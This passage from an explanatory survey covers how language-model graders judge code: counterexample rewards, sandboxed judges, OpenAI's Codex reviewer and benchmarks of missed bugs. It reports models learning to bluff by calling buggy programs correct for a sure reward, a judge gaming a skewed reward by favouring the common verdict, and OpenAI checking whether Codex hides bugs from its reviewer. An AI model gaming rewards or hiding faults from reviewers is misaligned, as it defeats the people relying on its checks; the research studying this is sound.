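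CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, but a person has to read every critique. A critique can also earn a high rating by convincing the reviewer of a bug that does not exist. Later work tested the critique's claim instead of relying on the reviewer's opinion.

### Paying for a counterexample

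The simplest test of a claimed bug is a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong result. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to supply a counterexample whenever they called a program buggy.

They created the bugs by changing reference solutions to MBPP exercises in one place, for instance by swapping a comparison, shifting a constant by one or dropping a condition. They kept a changed program only if it failed at least one hidden test, which left 7,358 buggy programs for 726 problems. One of them should compute the n-th term of an arithmetic progression:

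```python
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d
    return tn
```

The reference solution has `n - 1` where the buggy version has `n - 2`. The call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` is a valid counterexample because the reference returns 9 and the buggy version returns 7. A checker confirms this by running both programs.

Before introducing any reward, Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct to imitate 1,059 worked examples, which covered both correct programs and buggy ones with a counterexample. On new problems, the share of buggy programs that the model recognised rose from 62% to 66%, and the share of correct programs that it accepted rose from 71% to 80%. The share of its counterexamples that were valid rose from 61% to 74%.

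In the reinforcement learning that followed, a valid counterexample earned a reward $r$, and an invalid one earned nothing. The verdict "correct" always earned $b = 0.3$, even when the program was buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left out hidden tests, which could have exposed these false verdicts, so that every buggy program represented one that a developer's tests would miss.

### When the reward teaches bluffing

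Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always pays $b$. Looking for a counterexample pays $r$ with probability $p$, the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid, so its average reward is $pr$. A first guess is that the model keeps looking for bugs if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

With $p$ at 0.735 and $b$ at 0.3, this requires $r$ to be at least 0.41. The table gives the results for the coding model after 100 training steps, with one run per setting.

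| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs recognised | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At 0.95, the model stopped reporting bugs altogether. At 1.25, it also fell to 0% before it began to recover. The simple comparison misses this early fall because it ignores the correct programs in the training data. On those programs "correct" is the right verdict, and rewarding it there makes it more likely on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore derive a stricter condition for a training step to make the model report more bugs:

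$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

$\tilde{p}$ is the success rate $p$, weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct programs. At the start of training, the condition required $pr/b$ to be about 2.1. The pull weakens once the model reliably accepts correct programs, which explains the recovery at 1.25.

Rewarding the model too much for finding bugs makes it call correct programs buggy. This happened above a ratio of about 2.2, and at 3 the model accepted fewer than half of the correct programs. Phi-3.5-mini, the other model, behaved similarly. It recognised only 3% of buggy programs at a ratio of 0.95 and accepted only 52% of correct ones at 3.

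Even at the best ratio, the reward changed the grader's strictness more than its ability to tell the two kinds of program apart. Youden's index $J$ rose from 0.33 to 0.46 with fine-tuning on worked examples, then to 0.53 with reinforcement learning at a ratio of 2. The second increase is small enough to be chance with 337 programs of each kind. The share of counterexamples that were valid did rise under the reward, from 73% to 80%.

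Bottman and Oblomkov ran more experiments on logic puzzles, where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a checker recovered from an early fall. Four other runs rewarded "bug" verdicts at random, with the same average initial reward, and all four collapsed. Checking the evidence helps because the model's reward increases as its evidence gets better.

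The puzzles also suggest that a model does not always miss the problem when it gives a false acceptance. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to read the right verdict from the model's internal activity. In ten models that had since learned to bluff, the same classifier still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUC of at least 0.92. They did not repeat this test on code. If the result holds there, some graders may accept bugs that they have in some sense detected, and improving how well they read code would not fix that.

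### Showing the judge output or tests

A model trained to give counterexamples still grades a program only by reading it. The developer gets new evidence of how the program behaves only when the verdict is "buggy" and they run the counterexample. Showing the judge some of the program's output gives it that kind of evidence before it decides.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where people compare programs by two anonymous models after seeing them run. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery both looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working page. From more than 14,000 conversations, they selected about 4,700 with votes to measure how often LLM judges agree with people. Most judges agreed with the voters substantially more often when given the results of running the programs, such as screenshots.

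That benchmark measures preference, and a voter may prefer a good-looking page with a hidden bug. The voters had also seen the programs run, so the output let the judges see what the voters had based their choice on. For functional correctness, output helps only if the input triggers the bug. The broken merging function correctly turns [1,3] and [2,5] into [1,5], and a judge that saw only this run would have one more reason to accept the function.

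The judge therefore needs inputs that are likely to expose a fault. One solution is to have a model write unit tests and then run them, whereas Gemini, in the experiment by Moon et al., had to predict the results of its own tests by reading. But the tests can be wrong. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was considerably worse at writing correct tests for MBPP exercises than correct programs. Better prompting and majority votes improved the tests, but using them to choose among several programs still gave worse results than the model's ordinary output.

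*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that generated tests and direct verdicts both perform poorly on harder problems. Combining them consistently worked better than using either alone. One would expect this if the two methods make partly different mistakes, for example if a judge overlooks a boundary case that a test covers. The paper also found that tests were more accurate and varied when the model wrote them one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when it wrote each independently.

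### A judge that can run the program

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a model, Arbiter, a sandbox in which it could run the program on inputs of its choice. Arbiter gives a verdict and a diagnosis. If it rejects a program that compiles, it also supplies a short script that generates a counterexample. It has no access to the official tests or a reference solution.

A sandbox helps only if the model uses it. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, on training data in which 85% of the programs were broken. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model had learned to favour the more common verdict, and its sandbox calls fell from about five per program to less than one.

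Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward for a correct rejection depend on evidence. A correct rejection earned at most 0.20 without a working counterexample, and up to 1 with a counterexample that broke the program. An acceptance earned 1, but only if the official tests agreed, a condition missing from the reward that Bottman and Oblomkov studied. Accepting a broken program was therefore rewarded only when those tests missed the bug. A counterexample that exposed a bug in an officially accepted program earned a bonus, and Deng and colleagues describe two such cases.

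They tested the result on 900 programs, written by people and several LLMs, for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The counterexample columns show the share of broken programs for which the model found an input that made them fail.

| Model | Verdicts, easy problems | Verdicts, hard problems | Counterexamples, easy | Counterexamples, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 66.4% | 64.6% | 32.0% | 21.7% |
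| The same with a sandbox | 85.6% | 65.3% | 79.4% | 45.9% |
| Arbiter (the same with sandbox and training) | 94.2% | 84.5% | 96.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 94.8% | 82.4% | 94.5% | 87.6% |

Two thirds of the programs are broken, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 67% of the time. Qwen did no better when it only read the code. On easy problems, access to a sandbox was enough to raise its accuracy above that level. On hard problems, the sandbox doubled the number of counterexamples it found, but its verdicts improved only after training.

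Claude Opus 4.8 nevertheless matched Arbiter's verdicts without running any code, and found more counterexamples on hard problems. A strong enough model can evidently work out much of what a weaker one has to run the program to learn. A developer with a smaller model can use a sandbox and training instead of a much more capable judge.

Deng and colleagues also used a harder set of 1,046 contest submissions that had passed the standard tests before another user found a bug. Qwen broke 11% of them by reading the code, 31% with the sandbox and 51% after training. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%. Every program in the set has a bug, so the results don't show how often a model raises false alarms.

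The policy can also use a counterexample to work out what to fix. On problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs using either Arbiter's feedback or the contest's own verdicts, which don't show why a program failed. Its expected score was 385 points with Arbiter's feedback, above the gold-medal threshold, and 335 with the contest's verdicts.

Running a program supports accepting it much less strongly than rejecting it. A counterexample proves that a program is broken, but a failed search for one may only mean that the model tried the wrong inputs. Deng and colleagues tried to reduce Arbiter's false acceptances by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each one. On hard problems, their figures imply that the false acceptance rate fell from 11% to 7%, while the false rejection rate rose from 23% to 37%. For a policy that solves 5% of its problems,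 the share of accepted programs that are correct would rise only from about 27% to about 31%. They left the penalty out of the final model.

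## Graders in practical use

Companies use graders every day to train coding models and to review code before it goes into a product. The figures they publish mostly describe the comments a grader made during review. To learn how many bugs the grader missed, someone has to test it on code with known bugs.

### Rewards for training coding models

Cognition, which makes the coding model SWE-1.5, uses three kinds of grading in training. Tests check correctness, rubrics (written lists of criteria) cover code quality and approach, and an agent tries out the finished product's features in a web browser. To make the grading harder to exploit, human experts look for ways to get around it. Cognition reports that several rounds of this exposed many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced false acceptances, but says the method needs more research. The gaps it mentions were in tests, so this is little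 evidence of how often the rubrics reward plausible but broken code.

OpenAI's most detailed statement is in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). During training, OpenAI wants its automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. This fits the experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues, where false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a policy that learns to satisfy such checks may write overly cautious or stylised code. They don't give the checks' error rates or say whether a policy has exploited one.

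### OpenAI's code reviewer

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which someone normally reviews before merging it. OpenAI trained its Codex models to review pull requests and runs the reviewer on every internal one. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Like Arbiter, it can run code, and it can also search the whole project. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

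They put precision (the share of comments that are correct) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports), because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. By their formula, a comment is worth making if

$$P\,S - V - (1-P)\,F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost saved by catching the bug, $V$ the cost of checking the comment, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm.

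Suppose a developer takes 5 minutes to check a comment and loses another 10 if it is a false alarm. If a missed bug would take up an hour later, the reviewer should report it when at least 21% sure. If the bug would take up only 20 minutes, the threshold is 50%. A reviewer that is 40% sure that the comparison in the merging function is wrong would report it in the first case but not the second. This makes sense if the aim is to save the developer time, but a developer who treats a review without comments as approval will merge the broken function. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk.

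### Why accepted comments don't reveal missed bugs

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests by people. OpenAI collected these figures itself and uses the authors' response to judge whether a comment was right. But an author may change the code because of a minor suggestion or ignore a comment about a real bug. Authors also often use Codex to make the change, and it has the same underlying model as the reviewer, so their response isn't a fully independent check.

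Even if pull request authors always responded correctly to review comments, the share of comments they act on would not account for bugs that drew no comment. For example, one reviewer might make 20 comments on 100 pull requests that each contain one bug, with 15 comments leading to a fix. Another might make 120 comments on the same pull requests, with 60 leading to a fix. The first reviewer has the higher share, 75% compared with 50%, but misses 85 bugs, while the second misses 40.

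Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so the set excluded any bug the earlier reviewer missed. The newer reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex, possibly because models tend to miss their own mistakes. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own programs least accurately in *CodeJudgeBench*.

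To look for signs that Codex is learning to evade its reviewer, OpenAI also compares how often the reviewer finds real problems in pull requests by Codex and by people. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that this comparison is only a proxy. If the reviewer found fewer problems in Codex's code, Codex might be writing fewer bugs or hiding them better. They also report that fewer merged pull requests have later needed a bug fix. This would be better evidence, because it reflects bugs that the reviewer missed, but they give no numbers.

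Other companies' measurements can have the same gap. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reports that the average time to merge a pull request fell by 58% after the company introduced a review bot. That drop doesn't show that the merged code works, since a reviewer that approved everything would also speed up merging. The company's measure of recall counts only suggestions that developers incorporated, so a bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed doesn't lower the score.

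### Reviewers tested on known bugs

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues at the software company Nutanix measured missed bugs directly in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026). They took bugs from SWE-bench Verified and looked for the pull request that had introduced each one. This gave them 174 pull requests, each with one known bug, from 11 open-source Python projects. Three LLM judges decided whether any of a reviewer's comments identified the known bug.

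Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the known bugs, or about 14 of the 174, but the judges counted 78.0% of its comments as useful. A high figure was likely because the judges were told to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. A team that looked only at usefulness would not know that the reviewer missed more than 90% of the known bugs.

Pereira and colleagues also tested four language models that read the changes without using tools or running code. The best two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs when they repeatedly criticised and revised their own reviews.

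These results may be slightly too pessimistic. Pereira and colleagues traced each bug to the pull request that last changed the faulty lines, but that pull request may only have reorganised them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and then had a language model check the matches, and the model rejected 432 of 1,168.

Yang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, tested ten models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 GitHub projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half surfaced later. The models worked in Copilot CLI, a Microsoft product, where they could explore the project and run code. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its first five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that surfaced later, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6,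 from about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%.

GPT-5-mini, the only model in both studies, found 33.7% of the bugs in the Nutanix study and, in the second study, 33.4% of the bugs that surfaced later. The similarity is partly luck, because the bugs and tools differed, but it suggests that the much higher scores in the second study come mainly from stronger models and from including bugs that human reviewers had already caught.

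Yang and colleagues also tested four of the models on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases at one company. Performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines.

People and Claude Opus 5 together would catch an estimated 82.1% of the bugs in the public projects. That estimate depends on the benchmark's design, since people caught half of the bugs by definition and the model caught 64.2% of the rest. Both benchmarks also contain only bugs that somebody eventually found, so neither can show how many remain undiscovered.

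### A false comment that nobody planted

The models in the study by Yang and colleagues usually opened the right file, even when they missed the bug. Across the six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug and 80.2% commented on that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The models spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of them.

In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, all the models approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour, which the code failed to implement. The comment in the broken merging function is wrong in the same way. In another case, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

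Yang and colleagues closely examined 20 tasks and found a few cases where the misleading comments came from the project itself, whereas Moon et al. had planted theirs. They inferred from the models' behaviour that the comments were the cause, but didn't test this by removing the comments and repeating the reviews.

### Fewer comments and more missed bugs

Copilot CLI's standard review prompt tells the model to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues compared it with a prompt that asked for a comprehensive review. The table covers bugs that surfaced after the code was merged, and it counts a bug as found if it was among the review's first ten findings.

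| Model | Findings per review, standard | Findings per review, comprehensive | Bugs found, standard | Bugs found, comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 | 5.4 | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 68.6% | 70.2% |

The standard prompt made three of the models miss 6 to 7 more bugs per 100 pull requests. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was small enough to be chance, perhaps because that model already reported many more findings.

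For every 100 pull requests, GPT-5.6 Sol identified 6 more known bugs but also produced about 180 more findings. Some of the other findings may have been real bugs too, but Yang and colleagues measured only recall, so the number of false alarms is unknown. A developer who wants a reviewer that reports fewer findings for daily work may still want one that reports more to decide whether code can be merged without a human reading it.

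Companies that sell AI code reviewers publish their own comparisons, which deserve less weight. Tenki describes its *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) as independent, but the benchmark ranks Tenki's own product first, with 84 of 122 bugs found in 50 pull requests. According to *AI code review benchmarks*, an overview by Qodo, another seller, Augment's product also leads Augment's own benchmark, which also has only 50 pull requests. The overview includes a benchmark by Martian as well, but part of Martian's benchmark relies on how developers respond to comments, so that part doesn't count bugs that drew no comment.

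### Patches that pass tests but not human review

METR (2026), an AI research organisation, studied the opposite problem, in which experts reject code that passes its tests. It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real pull requests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and addressed 95 SWE-bench Verified issues in three Python projects. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

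Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

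METR sorted the rejections by reason. Some patches didn't solve the problem, others broke another part of the project, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 4 Opus produced more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but many of the additional ones failed on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, so the result reflects more than taste.

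The maintainers couldn't use the projects' usual automated tests and style checks, and METR doesn't report running the patches to confirm the functional errors. Some of the maintainers' rejections may therefore be mistakes, like the false rejections by LLM judges. The models also had only one attempt at each patch, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

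An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), points more clearly to code quality as the problem. Agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it stood because of missing tests, poor formatting or other quality problems.

The main practical reason to keep a code grader alongside tests is that tests don't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. A grader that reads the code could assess both, and it might also catch some of the functional errors that tests miss. Scale Labs tested such a grader, which explores the project, writes a rubric and scores each patch against it without running tests. Its scores agreed well with test results (AUC 0.886), and Scale Labs reports that it also flagged problems that the tests missed. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that combines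 tests with rubrics, for which more than 20 open-source developers defined what they would merge.

Running the tests first also helps the grader, because a smaller share of the patches it sees are bad. When 20% of the programs were correct, the hypothetical judge from the section on selection raised the correct share to 43%. If tests remove the obvious failures and half of the remaining patches are good enough to merge, the same judge raises that share to 75%. But the remaining bad patches have all passed the tests, so a real judge would probably accept a larger share of them than the hypothetical one does. METR's patches would be well suited to measuring this, because maintainers have already said which ones they would merge.
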